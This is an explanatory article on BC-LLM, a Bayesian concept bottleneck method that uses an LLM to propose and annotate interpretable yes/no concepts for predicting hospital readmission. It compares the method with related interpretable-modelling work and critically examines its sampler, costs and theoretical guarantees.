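# Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors (BC-LLM), by Jean Feng, Chandan Singh and Colleagues

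## What the method is for and what it grew out of

Hospitals try to predict which patients will return soon after discharge, and much of the useful information is in the free text of discharge notes. BC-LLM builds a small, human-readable prediction model from such notes. A large language model (LLM) proposes yes/no questions about each note and answers them, and a Bayesian sampling procedure selects a few of the questions to keep. Jean Feng, Avni Kothari, Lucas Zier, Chandan Singh and Yan Shuo Tan posted the paper, *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

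Feng, Kothari and Zier work at the University of California, San Francisco, Tan at the National University of Singapore and Singh at Microsoft Research. Before the main conference, Feng and colleagues presented an early version at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on the statistics of LLMs, and in 2025 they brought the work to an ICLR workshop on explainable AI for science. They last revised the paper in December 2025. The third author also appears as "Luke Zier" in Microsoft's publication list.

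### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts in two steps. It first reduces the input x, here a note, to a few numbers φ1(x), …, φK(x), each of them the answer to one question. The question is a concept, and the LLM's answer for one input is an annotation. A simple formula, usually logistic regression, then turns the answers into a probability:

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(θ0 + Σk θk φk(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

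Y = 1 means readmission, the θs are weights fitted to past patients, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The note affects the prediction only through the K answers, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck" model.

In an invented example, the intercept θ0 is −2 and the three concepts are a history of frequent admissions (weight 0.9), substance dependence (0.7) and a scheduled follow-up appointment (−0.5). For a patient with frequent admissions, no substance dependence and a scheduled appointment, the sum is −2 + 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.6, and the risk is σ(−1.6), or about 17%. Without the appointment, the sum is −1.1 and the risk is about 25%. A doctor can check whether the note supports each answer and whether each weight has a sensible sign.

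The tests repeatedly use two measures of quality, the AUC and the Brier score. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random patient who stayed out of hospital, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The 17% prediction above scores 0.03 if the patient stays home and 0.69 if the patient comes back. If every predicted risk in a hospital were twice as high, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but the Brier score could get much worse.

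The answers in the example are hard concepts, which take the value 0 or 1. Many earlier CBMs used soft concepts, which take values in between, because they tend to raise accuracy. But the extra accuracy can come from information leakage, where information about the label reaches the predictor through a concept's value without being part of the concept's meaning. Suppose a model sorts photographs of birds by species and one of its concepts is "Does the bird have a grey breast?" Two of the species both have grey breasts, but the network behind the concept gives about 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, because it picked up some other difference during training. The predictor can then separate the two species with a cut-off at 0.8, even though the stated concept doesn't distinguish them. A reader of the model would wrongly believe that it tells them apart by whether they have grey breasts.

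BC-LLM therefore works almost entirely with hard concepts. The LLM may return a probability when a note or image leaves the answer unclear, but the procedure never trains the annotation step and the label prediction together, so training doesn't push the annotator to encode the label in its probabilities. This prevents the leakage in the bird example, though the LLM can still answer incorrectly.

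### The trouble with a fixed pool of concepts

Someone has to decide which questions to ask. Usually, an expert or an LLM writes a pool of candidate concepts in advance, and a person or an LLM annotates every input for every candidate. A sparse regression (one that sets most weights to zero) then picks the few concepts that predict best, so the final model can only use concepts that were in the pool.

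A pool can easily miss the concept that matters, as smoking shows. In a later paper, *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) point out that the concept could mean that a patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to quit, among many other refinements. Suppose the true readmission risk is 30% for current smokers and 10% for former smokers, the two groups are equally large, and the pool contains only "Does the note mention a history of smoking?" The answer is yes for both groups, so the model assigns everyone in them a 20% risk, which is wrong for every patient. The model's weights also misleadingly suggest that having smoked at any time is what matters, and a hospital might design a programme around that.

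A bigger pool helps only up to a point, because every input must be annotated for every candidate. A thousand notes and a thousand candidates require a million answers, nearly all of them about questions that the final model will drop. In the workshop version, Feng and colleagues listed three problems with existing CBMs: this need for dense annotation, the predefined concept set itself, and the lack of any rigorous statement of uncertainty about whether a chosen concept is relevant.

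BC-LLM replaces the list with a search, and it treats the right set of concepts as an unknown with a probability distribution. It starts from a prior, the probability of each concept set before seeing the labels (the outcomes to predict), and updates it to a posterior, the probability of each set after seeing the data. Nobody could write down a prior over all possible English questions, so BC-LLM uses an LLM to supply one. An LLM asked about heart patients, for example, is far more likely to propose kidney disease than the day of the week. The sampler then tests the LLM's proposals against data.

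Two earlier lines of work, both with Singh among the authors, had already put LLMs to use in building readable models.

### Aug-imodels: an LLM during fitting only

Singh, Armin Askari, Rich Caruana and Jianfeng Gao described Aug-imodels in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (*Nature Communications*, 2023). They started from the traditional text classifier that gives each word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights. Such a model is transparent, but it needs a separate weight for every phrase, and most phrases are rare. In one dataset of financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training set occurred only once.

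Their linear version, Aug-Linear, gets round this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a language model, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar lists. Aug-Linear passes each phrase through the language model BERT on its own, adds up the embeddings of all phrases in the input, and fits one weight vector w to the sum:

g(E[y]) = β + wᵀ Σi e(phrase i)

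Here e is the embedding and g is the link function, for example the log-odds. Because the formula is a sum, each phrase contributes a single number, its weight wᵀe(phrase). After fitting, one can store these weights in a dictionary and discard the language model. The weights also reflect how words combine, so "not bad" gets a positive weight although "not" and "bad" each get a negative one. The fitted model can also assign weights to phrases that never appeared in training. When a model was fitted on phrases of up to two words, its weights for three-word phrases had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human sentiment scores, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary model trained directly on three-word phrases.

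The second version, Aug-Tree, changes how a decision tree splits the data. The standard algorithm finds the single phrase that best separates the labels. Aug-Tree then uses GPT-3 to generate 100 similar phrases, discards any that make the split worse, and splits the data by whether a text contains any of the remaining phrases.

Across four text-classification datasets, Aug-Linear averaged 87.7% accuracy, against 83.4% for the best interpretable baseline, a weighted word count called TF-IDF. The gain was uneven, with almost none on a dataset of emotional tweets (89.5% against 89.2%). Singh and colleagues also stress that Aug-Linear beat GPT-J, a model with 10,000 times as many parameters. But they prompted GPT-J without training it on the tasks, and it averaged only 40.9%. A BERT model fine-tuned on each task is therefore a better comparison. It averaged 92.9%, so Aug-Linear gave up about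 five points of accuracy for transparency.

### QA-Emb: questions as features

Phrases are of limited use for explanation because a note can report a missed appointment in many wordings, and no single phrase covers them all. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) made each dimension of an embedding the answer to a yes/no question, such as "Does the input mention time?" The embedding of a text is then a row of zeros and ones that anyone can read, and training it means choosing the questions.

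They tested QA-Emb on brain data. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks activity in roughly 100,000 small regions of the brain called voxels. The task was to predict that activity from the ten words the listener had just heard. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts, some asking it to draw on neuroscience and others showing it examples from the stories. Smaller LLMs answered the questions. The researchers pruned the list with an elastic net, a form of regression that pushes the weights of redundant features to zero, and predicted the activity with a linear model.

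QA-Emb's predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with measured activity. Benara and colleagues report that this is 26% better than Eng1000, an established interpretable model with 985 word-based features, but the averages in their later table (0.114 for QA-Emb and 0.097 for Eng1000) imply about 18%. QA-Emb did 5% better than BERT embeddings and 7% worse than the best embeddings from the larger LLaMA models. Perhaps more strikingly, just 29 questions were enough to outperform the full Eng1000 model for one subject.

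The training stories contain about 154,000 ten-word windows, so asking an LLM 674 questions about each one requires about 104 million answers. To avoid repeating this for every new text, Benara and colleagues trained one small model to predict all 674 answers at once. It agreed with the LLM on 88.5% of answers, and its answers predicted brain activity almost as well as the LLM's.

A follow-up, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), cut the list of questions further and treated each one as a small theory of what some part of the brain responds to. It began with 606 questions, some written by hand, and kept 35 by stability selection, which favours features that a sparse regression repeatedly picks on different subsets of the data. The resulting model, QA-35, beat Eng1000 by 13.9% and LLaMA embeddings by 12.0%,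 reversing the 2024 ranking. With only five stories of training data, its lead over the best baseline grew to 43.4%. On recordings from electrodes placed on the brain, QA-35 together with simple acoustic features roughly matched an LLM baseline.

It is less clear how much of this lead is real. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026), a web page of published peer reviews, called the work solid but noted that LLaMA clearly wins in one of the three original subjects, and that the 43% gain appears to be a move from a correlation of about 0.015 to about 0.025. On the electrode data, QA-35 does poorly without the acoustic features. The reviewer also asked for a control that seems important, in which the LLM embedding is reduced to 35 dimensions by the same selection procedure to see whether it does as well as QA-35. If it does, the advantage comes from having few features, not from those features being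 readable questions.

Another of the reviewer's objections is directly relevant to BC-LLM. A different set of features could predict the brain data just as well but give quite different weights, so a map of the "journey" voxels shows one view among many. A single list of 35 questions doesn't show how many other lists would have worked as well.

### How the three methods differ

| | Aug-imodels | QA-Emb and QA-35 | BC-LLM |
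|---|---|---|---|
| Where the features come from | Phrases in the training texts; Aug-Tree adds similar phrases from an LLM | Questions that GPT-4, and for QA-35 also people, write before fitting | Questions that an LLM proposes again and again during fitting |
| How selection works | Aug-Linear weights every phrase; Aug-Tree screens phrases at each split | Sparse regression over a fixed list | Sampling that replaces one concept at a time |
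| LLM at prediction time | No | Yes, or a smaller model trained to imitate it | Yes, unless people answer the questions |
| Uncertainty about which features matter | Not reported | Not reported for the final list | A posterior probability for each concept |

By this comparison, QA-Emb is a fixed-pool method with a large pool. Benara and colleagues did suggest expanding the pool by having the LLM look at inputs that the current model predicts badly and write new questions about them. BC-LLM also goes back to the LLM for new concepts, but it shows the LLM a summary of what the current concepts leave unexplained across many inputs, and it can drop a concept that it accepted earlier.

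Aug-imodels keep a clear advantage in prediction time. Once fitted, Aug-Linear only has to look up coefficients in a dictionary and add them, while BC-LLM needs a person or an LLM to read each new note and answer the model's questions about it. A person can do this when there are only a handful of concepts, and for the clinical models in their 2026 paper, Feng and colleagues propose that clinicians answer the questions during the patient's visit.

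Aug-Linear's predicted probabilities were calibrated well enough that it could handle the half of the cases where it was most confident, and pass the rest to BERT, with a loss of only about half a percentage point of accuracy. These probabilities express uncertainty about the label. Neither Aug-imodels nor QA-Emb gives a probability that a given feature belongs in the model, and the Bayesian part of BC-LLM tries to provide one.

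The BC-LLM paper describes its relation to earlier work a little differently. Feng and colleagues cite QA-Emb as a precedent for annotation by LLM, and again for one of their baselines, in which an LLM proposes concepts once and never revises them. They group Aug-imodels with methods that distil a black-box model after it has been trained. This is odd, because the Aug-imodels paper has a title ending in "during training" and contrasts its models with after-the-fact explanations. But the grouping is partly justified, since the BERT model behind Aug-Linear had already learned each task before it supplied the embeddings.

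## How to run the concept search

BC-LLM first uses an LLM to reduce each input to keyphrases, which are short descriptions. For discharge notes, the example prompt from Feng and colleagues asks for descriptors of the patient's demographics, diagnoses and social circumstances, along with synonyms and more general terms. It limits each descriptor to two words and each note to 30 descriptors. One keyphrase can lead to different concepts. For example, "diabetes" could lead to a question about whether the patient has diabetes now or to one about diabetes in the family. The keyphrases will usually miss something in the note, but the LLM has to extract them only once per input.

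The procedure then fits a penalised logistic regression that predicts the label from the keyphrases alone. The LLM uses the keyphrases with the largest weights to write K initial questions, then answers each question for every input. After that, the search cycles through the K questions and tries to replace them one at a time.

### Proposing a replacement

Suppose K is 5 and the fifth concept is up for replacement. BC-LLM removes it, draws a random share ω of the inputs (half by default) and fits a "keyphrase model" to that half. This is a logistic regression on the answers to the four remaining questions together with the keyphrases, and it minimises

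average logistic loss + λ Σw βw²

The βw are the keyphrase weights, and λ is chosen by cross-validation. The second term is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the keyphrase weights towards zero because, with so many keyphrases, an unpenalised fit would pick up noise. The weights of the four concepts aren't penalised, so a keyphrase gets a large weight mainly when it predicts something the concepts don't. The LLM is then given the top keyphrases instead of the notes, because it can't take in hundreds of notes at once.

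The LLM receives this list, with the four remaining questions, and proposes M candidates for the fifth, each with a probability. In the paper's example, the top keyphrases include "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", and the LLM proposes "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" with a probability of 0.4. This question is broader than either keyphrase. The list doesn't show whether that breadth helps, so the later steps have to test it.

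The prompt tells the LLM to work down the list from the most predictive keyphrase, and it bans several kinds of question:

- either/or questions that join two unrelated things, such as stomach pain or being female
- questions with nearly the same answer for everyone, such as whether the patient is sick
- vague questions, such as whether the patient has "difficulty", which could be financial or physical
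- near-duplicates, meaning questions whose answers would agree (or disagree) with an existing concept's more than 95% of the time

These bans keep the model readable, but they also restrict which concepts it can find. If the real risk factor were "lives alone or has no telephone", BC-LLM would have to use two of its few concepts to represent it.

The prompt can include or omit the label's meaning. If it includes "we are trying to predict readmission", the LLM's medical knowledge guides the search. Feng and colleagues omitted the meaning in their test on bird photographs and asked only for concepts that predict "Y".

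Next, the LLM annotates every input in both halves of the data, using one query per input to answer the questions for all M candidates. BC-LLM then decides whether to replace the removed concept with one of the candidates.

### Metropolis-within-Gibbs sampling

The search should visit concept sets in proportion to their posterior probability. Gibbs sampling does this by redrawing one concept at a time from its distribution given the other K − 1. Drawing directly from that distribution is impossible when the options are all possible English questions, so Metropolis-within-Gibbs sampling draws a candidate from another distribution Q and accepts it with a probability that corrects for the difference between the two distributions.

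Write C for the existing concept set and C′ for the same set with the existing concept c replaced by the candidate c′. With y for the labels, the acceptance probability is

α = min{ 1, [p(C′ | y) / p(C | y)] × [Q(c) / Q(c′)] }

Every probability here also depends on the inputs, and Q also depends on the other K − 1 concepts. The first ratio favours the set with the higher posterior probability. The second corrects for how often the LLM proposes each concept. Suppose two concepts are equally probable given the data, but the LLM proposes the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. Without the correction, the sampler would hold the first concept four times as often. With the correction, the sampler accepts a move to the first concept only a quarter of the time (0.2 / 0.8) and always accepts a move to the second. Moves in the two directions then balance, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1.

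The sampler sometimes accepts a candidate that is worse than the existing concept. If it never accepted a slightly worse one, its samples couldn't show how many alternatives the data allow. Accepting worse candidates would be wasteful if the aim were just to find one good model, and HACHI, the clinical system in Feng and colleagues' 2026 paper, instead picks the best candidate on validation data.

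### Why the LLM sees only part of the data

The rule doesn't specify what information the LLM should be given when it makes a proposal. Feng and colleagues first consider having it propose from its prior, without any data. The acceptance ratio then reduces to p(y | C′) / p(y | C), which compares how well the two concept sets explain all the labels, so the test is valid. But most proposals would be irrelevant, and each rejected one would still require annotating every input. If the prompt also hid the meaning of the label, the LLM would have almost no information on which to base a proposal.

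The opposite design is to show the LLM a summary of all the data and treat its proposal as a draw from the full posterior. Then Q(c) is proportional to p(C | y) and Q(c′) to p(C′ | y), so everything in the acceptance ratio cancels, α is always 1, and the sampler accepts every proposal. This would be ideal if LLMs were perfect at Bayesian reasoning, but because they aren't, the sampler would also accept concepts that are plausible but wrong.

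BC-LLM splits the data instead. Call the half used for the proposal S and the held-out half H, with labels yS and yH. The LLM's proposal counts as a draw from the partial posterior, the distribution of the concept given the other concepts and the labels in S only:

Q(c) = p(c | other concepts, yS)

Bayes' rule lets one take in the data in two steps, with the posterior after S serving as the prior for H. So

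p(C | y) ∝ p(yH | yS, C) × Q(c)

and the same holds for C′ and c′. The constant of proportionality is the same in both cases because C and C′ share their other K − 1 concepts. Substituting both into the acceptance ratio gives

[p(yH | yS, C′) × Q(c′) × Q(c)] / [p(yH | yS, C) × Q(c) × Q(c′)] = p(yH | yS, C′) / p(yH | yS, C)

The Qs cancel, leaving the likelihood of the held-out labels under the candidate set divided by their likelihood under the existing set, with each set's weights learned from S. If the log-likelihood is −60 for the existing set and −57 for the candidate set, the ratio is e³, or about 20, and BC-LLM accepts the candidate. If the candidate set's log-likelihood is −61 instead, the ratio is e^(−1) and the chance of acceptance is 37%. One intermediate line of the printed proof conditions the proposal probabilities on all the labels, which would make the ratio 1 again. These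 probabilities should depend only on the labels in S.

The kidney question comes from the keyphrases of one half of the patients, and data from the other half are used to decide whether to keep it. BC-LLM draws a new split at every update, so every patient's data eventually help to choose concepts, and the held-out half can't serve as a test set for the finished model.

If the LLM's proposals were draws from partial posteriors that all came from a single prior, the sampler's updates would leave the full posterior unchanged, making it a stationary distribution. No LLM is that consistent, and Feng and colleagues prove a separate large-sample result for when this assumption fails.

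The held-out likelihood is hard to compute because it averages over all the weights that are plausible given S. Sampling those weights would mean running a second sampler inside the first. BC-LLM instead uses a Laplace approximation, which treats their distribution as a bell curve centered on the most probable weights. The average then has a simple formula, and the approximation improves as the data grow. A reimplementation in scikit-learn should set the parameter C to γ², the prior variance of the weights. The paper's appendix gives 2γ², but the library's penalty already includes the factor of one half.

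### Testing several candidates at once

Annotating one candidate per query would be expensive, since the LLM would have to read the whole note for a single answer. BC-LLM therefore uses a multiple-try version of the update, in which the LLM proposes M candidates and the sampler picks one of them to test. Each candidate m gets a weight

w(m) = p(yH | yS, set with m) × Q(m)

and the sampler picks a candidate with probability proportional to its weight. The existing concept c gets a weight in the same way. The picked candidate replaces it with probability

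α = min{ 1, [Q(c) × total weight of the M candidates] / [Q(picked) × total weight of the existing concept and the unpicked candidates] }

With a single candidate, this reduces to the ratio of held-out likelihoods above. The standard multiple-try method, which Liu, Liang and Wong published in 2000, draws M − 1 further proposals to account for the reverse move. BC-LLM reuses the unpicked candidates instead, so it doesn't have to annotate a second batch.

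Here is an invented example with two candidates. All the weights in the table are multiplied by e^60 to make them easier to read, which doesn't change the probabilities.

| | Stated probability | Held-out log-likelihood | Weight | Chance of being picked | Chance of acceptance if picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing concept | 0.2 | −60 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Candidate A | 0.4 | −57 | 8.03 | 0.99 | 1 |
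| Candidate B | 0.3 | −61 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

For A, the ratio is 0.2 × 8.14 / (0.4 × 0.31), or about 13, so the sampler always accepts it. For B, the ratio is 0.2 × 8.14 / (0.3 × 8.23), or about 0.66, so B has a 66% chance of acceptance, compared with 37% if it were the only candidate. The chance can be higher because the sampler has already weighed B against A and is unlikely to pick B. Overall, B enters the model in less than 1% of such updates.

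The LLM's stated probabilities matter more when the concepts predict the held-out labels about equally well. If all three predict them equally well, the sampler picks A in 57% of updates and accepts it in 70% of those, so A enters the model in 40% of updates. If the LLM had given A a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.4, A would enter in 25% of updates on the same data.

Relying on the stated probabilities is a weak point because they are the LLM's own report rather than a measurement of how often it proposes each concept. An LLM that states 0.4 for the kidney question might propose it in nine runs out of ten. The single-candidate update doesn't have this problem because the Qs cancel, so only the batched update needs their values. The derivation also assumes that the M candidates are independent draws, but the LLM writes them as one list and is told to merge any that overlap.

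The true probabilities are hard to get. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, points out that some commercial providers don't disclose them. When an LLM reasons in writing before it answers, many different passages of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so its total probability is intractable. Domke has an LLM write many complete statistical models for a problem and weights each by how well it explains the data. The LLM influences the result only through which models it writes, so the method doesn't need stated probabilities. But the LLM writes those models from a description of the problem, without using patterns in the observed labels, much as in the first of the two simple designs above.

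### Settings and cost

Feng and colleagues set ω, the share of the data used to propose concepts, to 0.5. A smaller share gives the LLM less information, so its proposals are more varied but less relevant. As the share grows, the proposals become more alike and may fit quirks of the dataset, and fewer inputs remain to test them. They set M, the number of candidate concepts, to 10 because the first few candidates tend to be the best and an LLM can reliably answer only a limited number of questions in one query.

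The experiments use five passes (T = 5), which produce far fewer samples than the thousands usual in Bayesian sampling. To make so few passes workable, the sampler starts with a greedy pass that takes the most probable candidate each time instead of drawing one at random. The last 20 concept sets are kept as posterior samples, and their predictions are averaged. With K = 5, those 20 sets cover only four passes, and consecutive sets share at least four of their five concepts. Feng and colleagues recommend a T of about 10 for anyone who wants to know which concepts matter as well as get accurate predictions. The bird experiments also capped the search at 25 updates, so for families with ten concepts it stopped halfway through the third pass.

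An update with GPT-4o-mini takes less than a minute for text and a few minutes for images on an ordinary laptop. The public code repository, *BC-LLM* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2025), includes a command for each experiment. For example, `scons exp_mimic` runs the experiment on simulated outcomes from clinical notes. Users have to supply their own access token for OpenAI or Hugging Face models.

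The paper is too generous to BC-LLM when it calls the method significantly cheaper than a standard CBM. It compares on the order of T × K queries per input for BC-LLM with W queries for a CBM that has W preset concepts, where W is typically in the hundreds or thousands. With K = 5 and T = 5, BC-LLM makes 25 updates and so needs 25 annotation queries per input, but each query covers ten candidate concepts, so it may annotate up to 250 candidates per input. One of the paper's own baselines for the bird photographs has 370 preset concepts, which would take 37 queries per input if the LLM also answered those ten at a time.

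| | Concepts annotated per input | Queries per input, ten concepts each |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM, K = 5, T = 5 | up to 250 | 25 |
| BC-LLM, K = 5, T = 10 | up to 500 | 50 |
| 370 preset concepts | 370 | 37 |
| 1,000 preset concepts | 1,000 | 100 |

BC-LLM also needs one query per input to extract keyphrases and one to annotate the initial concepts, which brings the total from 25 to 27 queries per input. That is about a quarter fewer than the 370-concept baseline needs, but with T = 10 BC-LLM needs more queries than the baseline. It needs far fewer only when the alternative is a pool of a thousand or more concepts. The better argument for BC-LLM is that it uses the data to choose its 250 candidates.

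### A later design without the split

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) applies a similar sampler to whole models written in English. One such model might be the rule that a sequence of four digits belongs to class 1 if the digits add up to an even number. An LLM applies the rule to each input. The method keeps ten of these models and combines their predictions by vote. Zhang, Lian and Li describe BC-LLM as the earlier method closest in mechanism, but note that it searches only for the features of a fixed linear classifier.

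In the version called VPP-MH, each step draws ten training examples and shows the LLM how the current hypothesis did on them. The LLM writes a revision, and the sampler accepts it with probability

min{ 1, p(batch | revision) / p(batch | current hypothesis) }

on the same ten examples. The formula looks like BC-LLM's, but nothing is held out. A revision can pass by fitting quirks of the ten examples that prompted it, and a likelihood ratio on its own would be correct only for proposals made from the prior, without those examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the prior and proposal terms because they can't compute them, and that the result only approximates the posterior.

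A veto on the same data may still be better than none. On the even-sum task, VPP-MH had 97.2% accuracy, against 75.0% for a version that accepted every revision, and on a simple regression task it had less than half the error. On a third task the veto made no real difference. But each figure is an average over three runs, and VPP-MH's accuracy on the even-sum task varies widely across the paper's tables. With the same ten hypotheses, it is 90.6% in the main results but 75.6% in a test of how many hypotheses to use, which is no better than accepting every revision.

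Zhang and colleagues recommend their other version, VPP-SMC, which has no accept/reject step. It weights each hypothesis by its fit to the last 40 examples and replaces weak hypotheses with copies of strong ones. VPP-SMC had 100% accuracy on the even-sum task in all three runs. The 40 examples include earlier batches that the LLM used to write its revisions, so this version also doesn't separate proposal data from test data.

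## How to read and check its uncertainty

BC-LLM outputs 20 CBMs, each made of one of the last 20 concept sets and its fitted weights. It predicts a new patient's risk by averaging the 20 models' predictions. For each concept, Feng and colleagues report the share of these sets that contain it. If a question about substance dependence is in 15 of the 20 sets, its share is 75%. This share estimates the posterior probability that the question belongs in a K-concept model, given the data, the LLM's prior and the LLM's answers. It does not estimate the probability that substance dependence causes readmissions.

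The averaged prediction uses more than K concepts. With K = 5, the first of the 20 sets contributes five concepts and each later set can add one, so the average may depend on as many as 24 questions. Someone has to answer all of them for each new patient. The average of several logistic regressions also no longer has one weight per concept. A hospital that wants five questions on a form has to choose one set, and predictions from that set alone don't reflect doubt about which concepts are right.

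### Near-duplicates and coarse shares

Shares are misleading when several questions ask nearly the same thing. Suppose eight of the 20 sets ask about a history of kidney disease, seven ask about chronic kidney disease, three ask about reduced kidney function and two ask nothing about kidneys. Then 90% of the sets contain a kidney question, but a reader who sees that the highest share is only 40% might conclude that kidney disease probably doesn't matter. BC-LLM makes it more likely that similar questions will split the share this way, because it bans near-duplicates within a set, so each set can include only one of the wordings.

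A common rule in Bayesian statistics is to keep every variable with a posterior probability of at least 0.5, which would drop all three questions in the kidney example. In *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018), Barbieri, Berger and colleagues analyse this failure for linear regression with exact copies of a variable. They prove that, under a standard prior, the best choice for prediction depends on the joint probability that at least one copy is in the model. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Ghosh and Ghattas recommended in 2015 that analysts routinely calculate joint probabilities for correlated variables.

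Extra wordings of the same concept can also distort a prior. If each of ten copies of a variable has an independent 10% chance of being in the model, there is a 65% chance that at least one is included. Barbieri and colleagues warn about such priors. BC-LLM should avoid the simplest form of the problem, since the LLM's probabilities for one place in the concept set ought to add up to 1 across all wordings.

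Feng and colleagues make duplicates visible by drawing a tree that groups similar concepts and printing each concept's own share beside it. To find a group's joint share, a reader still has to count the sets that contain at least one of its concepts. Deciding which concepts belong together takes judgement, since "has ever smoked" and "smokes now" could count as one concept or two.

The shares are also coarse, since 20 updates with K = 5 challenge each concept only four times. A concept that enters and is replaced on the next pass appears in five of the 20 sets, a share of 25%, and a concept that survives all four challenges has a share of 100%. These 20 sets carry much less information than 20 independent samples would.

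Longer runs help, but a variable that matters can still get a low probability. *MCMC algorithms for Bayesian variable selection in the logistic regression model* (2014) includes a simulation with 500 variables, five of which mattered. As the runs grew longer, the median estimated probabilities for those five settled between about 0.2 and 0.4. In individual datasets, on average one of the five had a probability below 0.05. These low probabilities could result from a chain that moves too slowly between good sets of variables, correlation among the variables, or both.

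A practical check is to run BC-LLM several times with different random seeds and compare the joint shares. If the kidney group has a share of 90% in one run and 20% in another, the runs were too short. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the shares are reliable, because the LLM's biases may affect every run in the same way.

### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, concerns very large datasets. For a concept set C, let L(C) be the highest average log-likelihood that a logistic regression on those concepts could reach in the whole population:

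L(C) = max over θ of E[log p(Y | X, θ, C)]

The best set is the one with the highest L. If the sampler runs long enough, the fraction of time it spends at each set follows a stationary distribution. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of the best set under this distribution tends to 1 as the number of inputs grows. The proof doesn't require the LLM's proposals to be consistent with any single prior, or the true relation between concepts and label to be logistic.

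The idea behind the proof is a balance of flows. In the long run, the sampler leaves the best set as often as it returns to it, so

share of time away from the best set ≤ (chance of leaving in one pass) / (lowest chance of returning in one pass)

The sampler leaves the best set of K concepts only by accepting a worse one. If the best set beats every other set by at least Δ in average log-likelihood per input, the chance of that is roughly e^(−Δh), where h is the number of held-out inputs. The sampler can return only if the LLM proposes the right concepts. If the LLM proposes a right one with probability at least η at every update, the chance of assembling the whole best set in one pass is at least about η^K. As the data grow, the chance of leaving falls towards zero, but this lower bound on the chance of returning doesn't shrink.

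This example uses K = 5, η = 0.1 and 500 held-out patients, and ignores sampling noise. The chance of returning to the best set is at least 1 in 100,000 per pass. With Δ = 0.05, the chance of accepting a worse set is e^(−25), or about 1 in 70 billion, and the sampler spends less than 0.001% of its time away from the best set. With Δ = 0.01, that chance can be as high as 1 in 150, and the bound on time away is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

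Several of the theorem's assumptions are demanding. There must be exactly one best set, apart from the order of its concepts, with a clear gap Δ to the next. No concept may be nearly a linear combination of the others in its set. Two wordings that always get the same answer violate both conditions, so the theorem does not cover the near-duplicates that make the shares hard to read. Counting such wordings as a single concept would still leave pairs like "smokes now" and "smoked in the past month", which differ for a few patients, and the gap between sets that differ only in that wording would be tiny.

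Besides good proposals from the LLM, the assumption requires that the best single replacement always be one of the concepts in the best set, whatever the other K − 1 concepts are. Suppose alcohol use and drug use each raise a patient's risk sharply. While neither is in the model, "uses any substance" may well predict better than either one alone, in which case the assumption fails. BC-LLM could still reach the right pair in later updates, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof also requires limits on how many concepts the LLM could ever propose and on how many different data splits the sampler can draw.

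One step of the printed proof is wrong but can be repaired. According to Lemma G.2, a matrix with non-negative entries whose rows each sum to at most β has Euclidean operator norm at most β. A matrix whose m rows are all (1, 0, …, 0) is a counterexample, since each row sums to 1 but the norm is √m. The step works if we measure row vectors in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of their entries, because multiplying a row vector by such a matrix multiplies that sum by at most β. This repair gives the flow bound above.

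The theorem is of little help in interpreting a share of 60%. It only covers the limit as the dataset grows, where the best concepts have shares of 1 and all others have shares of 0. Shares between 0 and 1 express uncertainty, but with a finite dataset there is no guarantee that, for example, concepts with a 60% share belong to the best set about 60% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't imply that five passes are enough. In the example above, the guaranteed chance of assembling the best set in one pass was 1 in 100,000. Stopping after five passes therefore relies on the LLM doing far better than the theorem requires. It may well do so, but this has to be tested empirically.

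### When the LLM answers wrongly

BC-LLM treats the LLM's answers as data. Suppose half of all patients smoke, and their readmission risk is 30%, against 10% for the rest. If the LLM mislabels one in five patients in each group, the patients it labels as smokers have a risk of 26% and the others 14%, an apparent difference of 12 percentage points instead of 20. More notes would narrow BC-LLM's uncertainty around the wrong figure. A different concept that the LLM labels more reliably could also replace smoking in the model, and the posterior would then concentrate on that concept.

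Other methods do model uncertainty about the answers. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes BC-LLM's posterior as uncertainty over concept sets. It also discusses Probabilistic CBMs, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023. In a Probabilistic CBM, the uncertainty about a concept rises when something hides the relevant part of an image.

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, filter out doubtful annotations before training. GPT-3 lists candidate concepts for each class of image, and an object detector looks for them in each picture and gives every detection a confidence score. The method keeps a concept for an image only if its score is at least 1 − λ. It chooses λ on a calibration set, which is a fifth of the original training images, using three losses. These are lower when the kept concepts fit the image better than other classes'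 concepts do, cover the candidates for the class, and differ from one another. For each loss, the method finds the smallest λ that satisfies

average loss on the calibration set ≤ α − (1 − α) / N

where α is the limit that the user sets and N is the number of calibration images. It then uses the largest of the three λs. Provided that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images (roughly, that they come from the same source), the expected loss on a new image is at most α.

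On a standard collection of bird photographs, this model had 75.5% accuracy, against 74.4% for the better of two baselines. On the species that each model classified least accurately, accuracy was 25.0% and 20.0%, respectively. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the method computes its losses from similarities between embeddings, and none of them measures whether a bird actually has yellow eyes.

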